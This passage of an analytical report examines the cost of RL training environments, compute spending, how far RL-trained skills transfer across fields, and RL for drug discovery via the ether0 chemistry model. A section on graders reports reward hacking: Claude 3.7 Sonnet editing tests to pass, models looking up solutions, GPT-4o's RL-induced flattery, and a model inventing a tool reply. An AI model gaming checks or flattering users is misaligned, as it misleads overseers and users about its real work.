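The disagreement affects whether Erdil and colleagues are right that cheap tasks are a false economy. Suppose that 30% of $200 tasks are useless, but only 5% of $1,000 tasks are. With $2,400 of compute per task, each usable cheap task costs about $3,700 and each usable expensive one about $3,600. With $450 of compute per task, the figures are about $930 and $1,530, so the cheap tasks are the better purchase unless the faulty ones do active harm.

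In August 2025 Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. Barber and Denain's later range of $200 to $2,000 is mostly below that. The LessWrong participant thought the prediction was at least ten times too high for the average task but agreed that some tasks would justify such prices.

### Whether chips or good tasks run out first

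Chips are a larger expense than environments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the company's spending for the first six months of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion of environments would equal about 6% of a year's compute and infrastructure bill. But that bill also includes the cost of serving customers. If RL accounted for a fifth of it, environments would cost 28% as much as RL compute.

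Both money and people limit how many good tasks a company can get. It can order more chips from an established industry, but it has to find, train and check the people who write good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of producing tasks at the required quality kept the business from earning more. Another said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. For this reason, the LessWrong participant expected spending on environments to stay at about a tenth of spending on RL compute.

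If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on tasks at $1,000 each, it would have a million tasks. On Mechanize's figures, training on all of them five times would use $2.4 billion of compute, about 13% of Anthropic's yearly compute bill. The high LessWrong estimate gives $5 billion, or 28%, and the middle one gives only $450 million. Buying five million tasks at $200 each would use five times as much compute, but more of it might be wasted on weaker tasks.

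So a large budget for environments does not by itself create enough RL work to justify a buildout made mostly of chips. Serving customers, pretraining and experiments have to justify the rest. An investor who expects RL to fill new data centres is also betting that the supply of good tasks will grow several times over.

Some people argue that developers have so far increased RL compute on poor environments, and that performance will jump once they get good ones. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* responds to this claim, and its title conveys its author's skepticism. The claim is hard to test from outside because developers do not publish the quality of their tasks. If it is correct, compute was not what held the models back, which is as much a reason to delay chip purchases as to make them.

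### Checks that models learn to exploit

RL also reinforces behaviour that fools the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. Patel and Kourabi report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program. In other coding environments, models have looked up the solution or opened later versions of the code that already contained the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of an environment's quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

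Difficult tasks make the problem worse. Suppose none of 64 rollouts solves a task honestly but one finds a way to cheat. The group's average reward is then about 0.016, and after standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the cheating rollout gets an advantage of +7.9, compared with +1 for an honest success on a task that half the rollouts solve. The task therefore teaches the model to cheat, whereas with a sound check it would have taught the model nothing, because every rollout would have scored zero. As models improve, developers need harder tasks, so they need to spend more on checking the graders.

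Checks can also reject good work. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing problems, after an audit of 138 problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. Engineers had already screened the set for quality, so even careful human review misses many faults. When a developer trains on a problem whose check rejects good work, it still pays for every rollout and may teach the model to avoid a correct solution.

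When the reward is people's approval, it can measure the wrong thing. Patel and Kourabi attribute part of GPT-4o's excessive flattery to RL on data about users' preferences. They also say Anthropic significantly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying its rewards and monitoring training. That work requires skilled staff, which adds a cost to RL that chip counts don't include.

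### How far software has replaced human authors

Developers have automated much of the work of building programming tasks. SWE-rebench narrowed about 450,000 code changes down to 21,336 usable tasks, using a language model to write the installation instructions and a program to run the tests. SWE-smith, another collection, uses a model to insert bugs into working programs and keeps only the bugs that break a test. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

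Mechanize's prediction that laboratories would move away from cheap, automatically generated tasks has therefore not held everywhere. Cursor's growing use of synthetic tasks is another exception. Because programs come with tests, developers can produce many tasks and discard the bad ones automatically.

Outside programming, people still do most of the writing for training tasks. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel found that people wrote most rubrics, though a few companies were trying to have models write them. More recent accounts from Mercor show that the company pays about two-thirds of its revenue to human contractors, which would be roughly $410 million for the first half of 2026. Its gross margin rose from about 27% last year to 33% in the second quarter, and it forecasts 56% by 2030. Even if automation accounted for all of that improvement, which Mercor's figures do not establish,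 people would remain one of its largest costs.

Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries. The comparison appears to leave out Mercor's contractors, who are not employees. It still suggests that making tasks is becoming a source of demand for chips, so the two inputs are partly substitutes.

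Some suppliers automate their work without telling the buyer. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes Chinese orders in which experts carefully prepared about 5% of the data and the supplier filled the other 95% with low-grade material, some of it synthetic. Developers now train models with and without each supplier's data, measure the difference and blacklist suppliers whose data does not help. Buyers would have less reason to run such tests if generated tasks were as good as expert ones. By contrast, Handshake employs about 800 experts full-time, much as Mechanize predicted the better suppliers would.

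### Skills bought one at a time

Dwarkesh Patel sees the need for this industry as a sign that models do not learn as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that people do not rehearse every piece of software they might use. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the industry to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules.

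Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that a model could easily learn this. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks, so a separate training project for each would cost more than it saved.

Developers can answer that they train a skill once and copy it to every user. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company. Foody, who has an incentive to play the problem down, similarly says that a model needs to know both how a task is done and how a specific company does it. Mercor's solution is to sell each company its own tests and training.

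Mechanize takes the opposite view of what many environments could achieve. It points out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used more training compute than the language model GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. Mechanize attributes the difference mainly to the training data. It argues by analogy that RL on a very wide range of tasks would produce general skills, rather than the narrow ones produced by training on a few kinds of task. A reader's reply below Patel's essay applies the same argument to agents, suggesting that enough varied practice might teach a model to enter an unfamiliar situation, take notes and work out what to do.

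One weakness of the analogy is that GPT-3 learned from text that already covered most subjects, whereas developers have to build each environment. Mechanize also profits if developers believe they need many more environments.

Patel and Kourabi, writing for SemiAnalysis, expect developers to train models in hundreds of specialised fields. They give one example of a model gaining a skill without explicit training: OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken. But they also write that models "optimize precisely to their training data", which is a reason to cover each field directly rather than rely on general skill emerging from a mix of training tasks.

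Buying skills one by one might be affordable even if Patel is right about how models learn. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If each occupation required 25,000 tasks, about as many as DeepSeek took from GitHub, and each task cost $1,000, the total would be $20 billion. That is ten times Mercor's annualised revenue in June, but close to the $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2026. Developers would also have to replace many of the tasks as models improved, and the $20 billion would not cover teaching models how individual companies work.

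Patel also argued that if models could learn like people, companies would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on them, and that AI developers' revenue was about 10,000 times too low. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the gap has narrowed while developers were still training skills in this laborious way. This suggests that such training can produce valuable models, but it doesn't show that the models now learn on the job.

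A developer can spread the cost of its tasks more widely if training in one field also improves a model's work in others. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities than other tasks do.

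## Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere: does the skill transfer?

If that founder is right, the tasks that are cheapest to produce improve a model's other work the least. The choice between a general buildout and narrow spending depends largely on transfer, the improvement that training in one field brings to others. If transfer is strong, one investment in RL serves many markets; otherwise, each field has to earn back the cost of its own training.

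Suppose that RL in one field costs $1 billion and the improvement earns the developer $400 million there, a loss of $600 million. If the training also delivers a third of that gain in each of nine other fields, it earns another $1.2 billion and repays its cost. If it instead makes the model slightly worse in those fields, losing $40 million in each, only $40 million of the original gain is left.

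### The same problems, two different models

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested transfer directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models of similar size on the same 48,000 mathematics problems: Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model, and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already learned to follow instructions. Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so each model saw each problem about twice. Only a correct final answer earned a reward. They then tested both models on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

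| Test | Subject | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests | Programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
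| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

In mathematics, Qwen's average score rose by 12 points and Gemma's rose by 2. Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. One model improved while the other got worse on eight of the 14 tests, so a developer could not have used one model's results to predict the other's.

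Averaged over all 14 tests, Qwen gained 3.4 points and Gemma 0.9. But both averages depend heavily on one reading test, CoQA, on which Qwen rose from 12% to 54% and Gemma from 52% to 79%. CoQA scores an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, so a model may gain a lot just by answering more briefly. Without CoQA, Qwen gained an average of 0.5 points and Gemma lost 1.1, which is almost no net transfer.

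Some of the losses look more like bad habits than lost ability. On one ToolUse problem, the original Qwen model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After RL, it made the same request, then generated a fake reply from the tool and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. A developer could probably correct this with a modest number of suitable tasks, but transfer was supposed to remove the need to buy tasks for each kind of work.

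Qwen did better when trained on a broader mix of problems. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems and kept the number of training steps the same, its score after RL was 30.2% instead of 23.6% on CodeContests, and 46.2% instead of 33.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. The gain in mathematics is the study's best evidence that practice in one field helps another, though it comes from one model and two closely related fields. Scores for tool use and instruction following were still lower after training than before.

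The researchers also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Imitation raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 to 63.0%, but it lowered Qwen's scores on ten of the 14 other tests and Gemma's on all 14. A few scores fell to exactly zero, which suggests that the models stopped answering in the required form. RL did much less damage, so it is a safer way to add a skill to a model that customers use for many purposes.

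### One attempt and a thousand attempts

Average scores do not show whether RL changes the range of problems a model can solve. Researchers study this by comparing Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, with Pass@1024, the share it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

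1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 1,024 attempts succeed at least once 64% of the time. Pass@1024 therefore measures coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. It can fall while Pass@1 rises if the model becomes more reliable on familiar problems but loses its rare successes on hard ones.

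| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3% | 82.7% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 27.8% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
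| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, but the falls were small and some may be due to chance. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, and Qwen's coverage changed by two problems on each. Of the two problems Qwen no longer solved after training, the original model had solved one only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once.

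The original model also needed a great many attempts to overtake the RL-trained one. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained Qwen still led at 256 attempts, by 78.9% to 75.9%. A customer who pays for a few attempts gets more from the trained model. The lost coverage would matter only to someone who can check answers automatically and pay for hundreds of attempts.

On BoxNet, a set of puzzles about moving coloured boxes to their targets, coverage rose sharply for both models even though they had trained only on mathematics. Gemma solved 14 puzzles it had never solved before but became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve, so its Pass@1 fell. On one of the newly solved puzzles, where the blue box had to visit a neighbouring square first, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

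RL can also remove an ability entirely. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After RL on mathematics and programming, every program the model wrote was too slow.

### Selecting a strategy or learning a new one

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether RL adds ability or only makes better use of what a model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve. The dispute matters to investors because, if RL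 only selects among methods the model already has, its gains run out once the model reliably picks the best one, and further progress needs a better base model. If RL adds ability, more RL compute can keep producing gains for longer.

Cheng and colleagues argue that selection alone could produce both results. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen before RL and another 16 after it, then used a language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the responses before RL used three methods, and all 16 responses after RL used the same one.

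After RL, 12.7% of the responses used a strategy that did not appear among the original model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because 16 responses are a small sample. A method that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples, and a second batch from that model would also contain some methods that were not in the first.

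Their mathematical account treats each response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training on one set of problems favours certain strategies, and some of that preference carries over to new problems. In the simplest case, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes:

P(works, after RL) = P(favoured and works, before RL) / P(favoured, before RL)

Suppose the original model picks method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only B works on the new problem. If training eliminates A, the chance of choosing B doubles to 60%. If it eliminates C, the chance rises only to 37.5%. If it eliminates B, the chance drops to zero and the model can no longer solve the problem. Two models that initially favour different methods can therefore respond differently to the same training, as Qwen and Gemma did.

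This account assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it is not evidence that RL never creates new ones. The runs were also short, whereas Microsoft AI (2026) reports sustaining RL over thousands of steps. Cheng and colleagues' results do fit the pattern Liu and colleagues described, in which coverage grows most where the original model rarely succeeds. Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the comparison can change when they check the reasoning as well as the final answer, since a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

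Measurements inside the models suggest that RL mostly selects skills a model already has. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* reports that mid-training changes more than 90% of a model's parameters and RL only about 5%, and that after RL a model represents information much as it did before. But a small change in parameters can still have a large effect on a model's behavior, as Gemma's box puzzle suggests. The distinction matters less to most buyers than to researchers, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useless for work that nobody can check easily. Raising its success rate to 70% is worth as much to those buyers as giving it a new skill.

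### What frontier models add

Transfer is harder to measure in the strongest models because developers train them on many fields at once. If a model trained on law and mathematics gets better at law, its score does not show how much of the gain came from the mathematics training.

Developers often train separately for different fields, which suggests that they do not rely on transfer alone. For its MAI-Thinking-1 model, Microsoft AI trained three specialists with RL: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Interconnects, a publication on AI research, describes a 2026 pattern in which developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. All the fields then share the cost of pretraining and of the chips that serve users, but the developer still pays for RL in each field separately. Separate runs do not prove that transfer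 is weak, since they may simply be easier to manage.

Some people who train models are more optimistic. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Beren Millidge of the model developer Zyphra in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Millidge described a possible future in which AI excels at everything people turn into a benchmark or an environment but still struggles with real work. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalises in practice.

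The three also discussed why RL has worked better than most of the industry expected a year earlier. 张's account for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, reports that Millidge attributes much of this to mid-training. In his view, large amounts of synthetic reasoning data bring a model about 80% of the way to its final state, and RL then refines it. If he is right, some of the return that people attribute to RL comes from mid-training.

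Millidge's other explanation resembles Ord's point that some bits are more useful than others. A model that imitates a worked solution has to match every token, including many that don't matter, whereas the single bit it gets from RL indicates whether the answer was right.

O'Neill thinks that smooth average progress hides sudden jumps on individual tasks. A model may go from a 0.5% pass rate to 90% on one task, much as Gemma did on the box puzzle, but the average over dozens of tasks improves steadily. O'Neill also credits some of the steady improvement to models' ability to extend what they learn to longer tasks. If each jump depends on practising that particular task, average progress could be smooth even with very little transfer.

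Schulman made the most direct claim about transfer, saying that training on tasks with checkable answers has also improved models on tasks that are harder to check. Schulman said there was no reason to expect this in advance. Such transfer would matter a great deal for a general buildout, because most office work is hard to check. But this was a practitioner's judgement, not the result of a controlled comparison. Schulman also described a drawback of RL, which is that models trained with it keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories.

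Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, was less impressed. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he called models' generalisation "inadequate" and was puzzled that they did so well on benchmarks and so poorly in practical use. He suggested that RL might be one cause. A developer that builds its training tasks to resemble the benchmarks would produce this gap. Models have improved a great deal since the interview, but benchmark scores alone cannot show that his objection no longer holds.

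OpenAI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 are the most impressive evidence of what such training can achieve. In September, the company published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Reasoning models learn mathematics largely from problems with known answers, so solving an open problem is good evidence that the skill transfers from exercises to research. But exercises and research are both mathematics. Software can also check a proof exactly, which it can't do for most work, so any number of attempts can fail as long as one succeeds. To show that mathematical training improves legal or medical work, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether their RL included mathematics, then compare them on that work.

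Transfer to AI research may be easier. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, discussed what the progress in mathematics implies for automating that research. Schulman considers AI research relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics.

### Skills with no practice data

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that success in such fields will not spread quickly to the rest of the economy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Reed mainly asks whether AI that automates AI research would soon surpass people at everything, but the argument applies equally to a developer that hopes RL on a few fields will be enough.

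Reed claims that models become good at what they practise. Programming was easy to practise because the internet holds enormous amounts of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. For example, Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but does not play it very well. Reed thinks a more efficient learner would not solve this problem, because many tasks have no records to learn from.

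Reed also does not expect simulation to supply the missing data. Without some access to the real task, a developer cannot tell whether success in a simulator would carry over to it. Reed notes that even in programming, where checks are unusually good, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. In business, the missing data is the reactions of customers and competitors, which do not exist until someone offers a product. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy for the models to acquire most skills.

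Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a similar view. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two researchers call synthetic data "a big mistake" on the grounds that the world is far more complex than any simulator. They have a stake in the argument because their company, Oak Lab, is building agents that learn continuously from experience.

Reed has less evidence about RL itself and admits that he or she may have misjudged the method. Reed argues partly that companies would surely have demonstrated broad generalisation by now if they had it. Cheng and colleagues found near-zero average transfer, which supports Reed, but they used small models and short runs. The BoxNet result counts against a strict version of Reed's claim, because both models learned to solve new puzzles without practising any.

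One commenter on the essay thought its weakest point was its assumption about how much real-world data is needed. If RL begins to generalise, or a few hundred robots can supply enough experience, developers won't need to wait for the whole economy to adopt their models. Another commenter said companies currently seem to get more task data from hired experts than from deployment. That fits Mercor's growth, and it means models could gain skills in new fields faster than customers adopt them, though developers would have to pay for expert data in each field.

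A third objection is that a simulator doesn't have to match the world if its purpose is to develop a better way of learning. Evolution shaped the human ability to learn in a world of hunting, and people later used that ability to reach the moon. Another reader doubted that simulators are anywhere near good enough, since scientists cannot yet simulate a worm with 302 neurons. Reed cites Patel in support, but the two reach very different conclusions from the same starting point. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks that missing learning abilities hold models back, yet expects superintelligence by 2030.

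Even if Reed is right, AI companies may still need at least as many chips, because deploying models throughout the economy takes a great deal of inference. But they would have to sell models that are still mediocre at a job to collect the data that makes them good at it, so income would arrive later and field by field. Organisations that hold records of real work could also charge AI companies for access. Reed thinks AI companies might respond by taking over industries one at a time, which would turn a general buildout into a series of narrow ones.

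One commenter described a cheaper way around the shortage, which was to train an AI in a simulation it had written itself. The task depended on slow feedback from the real world, so the commenter checked the crude simulation against the few real measurements available and then used it for training. It worked, though the commenter stressed that the task was far from the frontier of research. The approach still needed some real data, and how much a field needs depends on how well its simulators predict real outcomes.

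## Drug discovery and automated laboratories: training against simulators and experiments

Drug discovery is the usual example of a narrow field where models could learn from simulators, because a program can score a proposed molecule in seconds while a clinical trial takes years. The argument that a small buildout is enough for drug discovery holds only if these quick scores cover enough of the work to matter and a model can learn from them with few chips.

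### From target to approval

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe contributes to a disease. Chemists search for molecules that bind to the target and adjust the best ones so that they dissolve, reach the right tissue and do little harm. Laboratory and animal tests follow. Phase 1 trials then test safety and dose in a small group of people, phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work in patients, and phase 3 trials check this in a much larger group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve the drug. Companies often run further studies, called phase 4 studies, after approval.

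*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of each stage using data from thousands of clinical trial contracts. The table gives averages across all fields of medicine in 2018 dollars.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Chance of moving on | Cost per candidate | Cost per approved drug, including failures |
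|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | 68% | $12 million | $139 million |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 60% | $7 million | $57 million |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 36% | $21 million | $101 million |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 66% | $89 million | $154 million |
| FDA review and phase 4 | 16 (review only) | 88% | $44 million | $65 million |
| Total | 117 | 8.5% | $173 million | $516 million |

Only 8.5% of candidates that enter laboratory tests reach the market, so a company pays for about 12 of them per approved drug. It also waits nearly ten years for a return, and the cost of capital over that time raises the total to $879 million. Other estimates are much higher. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites one of $2.6 billion and up to 15 years. The laboratory figure is the least certain in the table because data on this stage are sparse, so Sertkaya and colleagues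 estimated it from an older study's ratio of laboratory to trial costs.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an improvement at each stage would save.

| Improvement | Saving per approved drug | Share of the $516 million |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests cost half as much | $70 million | 14% |
| Phase 1 success rises from 60% to 90% | $65 million | 13% |
| Phase 2 success rises from 36% to 54% | $100 million | 19% |
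| Phase 3 trials cost half as much | $77 million | 15% |

Raising the phase 2 success rate saves the most because so many candidates fail there, after the company has paid for all the earlier work. Even software that made the laboratory stage free would save only 27% of the total cost, or 40% with the cost of capital included, and the trials would still take almost six years.

### What a simulator can score

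Programs can answer some questions about a candidate well, but others need living cells, animals or patients.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| What shape is the target protein? | A program such as AlphaFold |
| Where does the molecule bind, and how tightly? | Newer programs, with laboratory checks |
| Will it dissolve, and can chemists make it? | Programs, approximately |
| Does it reach the right tissue without doing harm? | Cells and animals, then people |
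| Does acting on this target help patients? | Patients |

Du explains in *The Scientist and the Simulator* why biology is so hard to simulate. Computers can solve the equations of quantum physics for only tens of atoms. An approximation called density functional theory (DFT) can handle hundreds, and cruder models can handle millions. A gas contains far more molecules, but physicists can predict its behaviour from temperature and pressure because the molecules are interchangeable. A human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules with at least 130,000 types of interaction between them, and it can't be summarised this way because the details of a few interactions may determine whether it becomes cancerous. Animals are also poor substitutes for people; Du says that over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials.

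Models that learn from data have avoided some of these difficulties. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's 2021 model, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In Latent Space's *Automating Science*, Andrew White, a co-founder of the research organisation FutureHouse, recalls expecting this to require special machines that would solve one protein a day. D. E. Shaw Research had designed its own chips to simulate molecules. AlphaFold, he says, then predicted protein structures on a desktop GPU.

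AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a drug molecule might attach to a protein. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that grew out of this work, has built a system called IsoDDE that estimates how tightly the molecule will bind (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how molecules fit proteins. A molecule can fit its target perfectly and still fail if the target does not drive the disease. Dubach (*AI can now design drugs in seconds*) considers it plausible but unproven that better models of protein structure will raise phase 2 success rates.

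### Results in patients

Early clinical results for AI-discovered drugs show progress mainly in phase 1. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026), close to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, compared with 40–65% of drugs historically. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, no better than the historical average. The figures come from 75 drugs that had entered trials by 2023. Since 67 were still in trials then, the phase 2 figure is based on very few results.

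The difference between the phases makes sense if AI mostly improves a molecule's chemistry. Phase 1 success depends largely on how the body handles the molecule, which programs can partly predict, while phase 2 also tests whether the researchers chose the right target. But the review cites another explanation from Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI projects chose well-understood targets and chemistry, so their drugs were already less likely to have safety problems. Even if AI caused the entire improvement, raising phase 1 success to 90% would cut the cost of an approved drug by only about 13%.

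No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA should rule on in early 2027. Its status as AI-discovered is disputed because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

Results for other drugs are mixed. Insilico Medicine tested rentosertib in 71 people with a disease that scars the lungs. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on placebo lost about 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Bilodeau reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial.

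### ether0: reinforcement learning for chemistry

ether0, a language model for chemistry that FutureHouse released in June 2025, is a better test of reinforcement learning in this field than AlphaFold, which learned from known protein structures and did not use reinforcement learning. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how ether0 was trained from Mistral-Small-24B, a general model with 24 billion parameters, on 640,730 problems, each with a molecule or a reaction as its answer. The table lists some of the tasks.

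| Task | Problems | How the answer is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | 115,977 | A predictive model and code |
| Find a one-step way to make a molecule | 67,252 | A predictive model and a catalogue of ingredients |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 61,205 | Code compares it with the recorded product |
| Questions about crossing from the blood into the brain | 2,064 | Multiple choice, from laboratory data |
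| Questions about binding to receptors | 1,663 | Multiple choice, from laboratory data |
| Questions about the lethal dose | 342 | Multiple choice, from laboratory data |

The researchers used multiple-choice questions where no program could accurately score a new molecule. These questions cover properties that matter greatly in a drug, such as toxicity and whether it reaches the brain, but they make up only about 2.5% of the problems. The rest mostly test whether the model can name, complete, build or alter molecules, so a model trained this way gets far more practice at chemistry than at predicting what a drug will do in the body.

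Training began with 14,021 worked examples from DeepSeek's R1. Many had wrong answers, because R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on many tasks, but the examples gave the model a pattern for reasoning about molecules. The researchers then used GRPO to train separate specialists for different groups of tasks, trained one model to imitate the specialists' correct answers, and finally trained that model with GRPO on all tasks together.

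At times, as many as 90% of rollout groups taught the model nothing because every rollout in a group received the same score. The researchers therefore kept a list of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it. In one comparison, the share of useful groups stayed above 40% with the list but fell to nearly 20% without it, so the list roughly doubled the number of useful groups without using more chips.

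On tasks that required the model to write its own answer, ether0 beat general models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, and four human experts who could use drawing software but not search tools. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. It also needed less data to learn to predict reactions, reaching 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples, while an older specialist program scored 64.1% after nearly 480,000.

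This is good evidence that RL can teach a specialised skill cheaply, though general models have improved greatly since then. In training, ether0 also lost the original model's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions, which would matter in a general product. The tests did not measure whether any of its molecules would treat a disease.

### How much computing power this work has used

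The last stage of ether0's training ran on 384 H100 GPUs for four days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours, roughly a third of the figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. This would cost about $55,000 to $111,000 at the rental prices used earlier. The model generated 1.3 million rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens each. At 8N FLOP per token, generating and learning from them took no more than about 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the chips' peak capacity over four days. The earlier specialist runs add at most 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

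The table compares this with AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind trained on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for about 11 days, and with two drug companies' clusters. Recursion's BioHive-2 cluster has 504 H100s, and in October 2025 Eli Lilly announced a cluster with 1,016 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The estimates for the clusters assume they run for a full year at 30% of peak speed.

| Training run or cluster | FLOP |
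|---|---|
| ether0, all RL | at most 5 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaFold 2, all training | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Recursion's BioHive-2, one year | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Eli Lilly's cluster, one year | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest language model training runs, as of May 2025 | more than 10²⁶ |

Drug discovery has so far used much less compute than language model training. Eli Lilly's cluster would need more than four years to match the compute of one of the largest language model runs of early 2025. OpenAI has since used about 100 times as many GPUs to pretrain GPT-6 Astra.

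AlphaFold is the best example of a narrow model that needed little compute, because DeepMind trained it without starting from a general language model. FutureHouse, like Cursor, kept its costs down by starting from an existing base model. It built ether0 on a general language model from Mistral. If Mistral pretrained that model on 10 trillion tokens (an illustrative round number), pretraining took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as all of ether0's RL.

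### How errors in a simulator become habits

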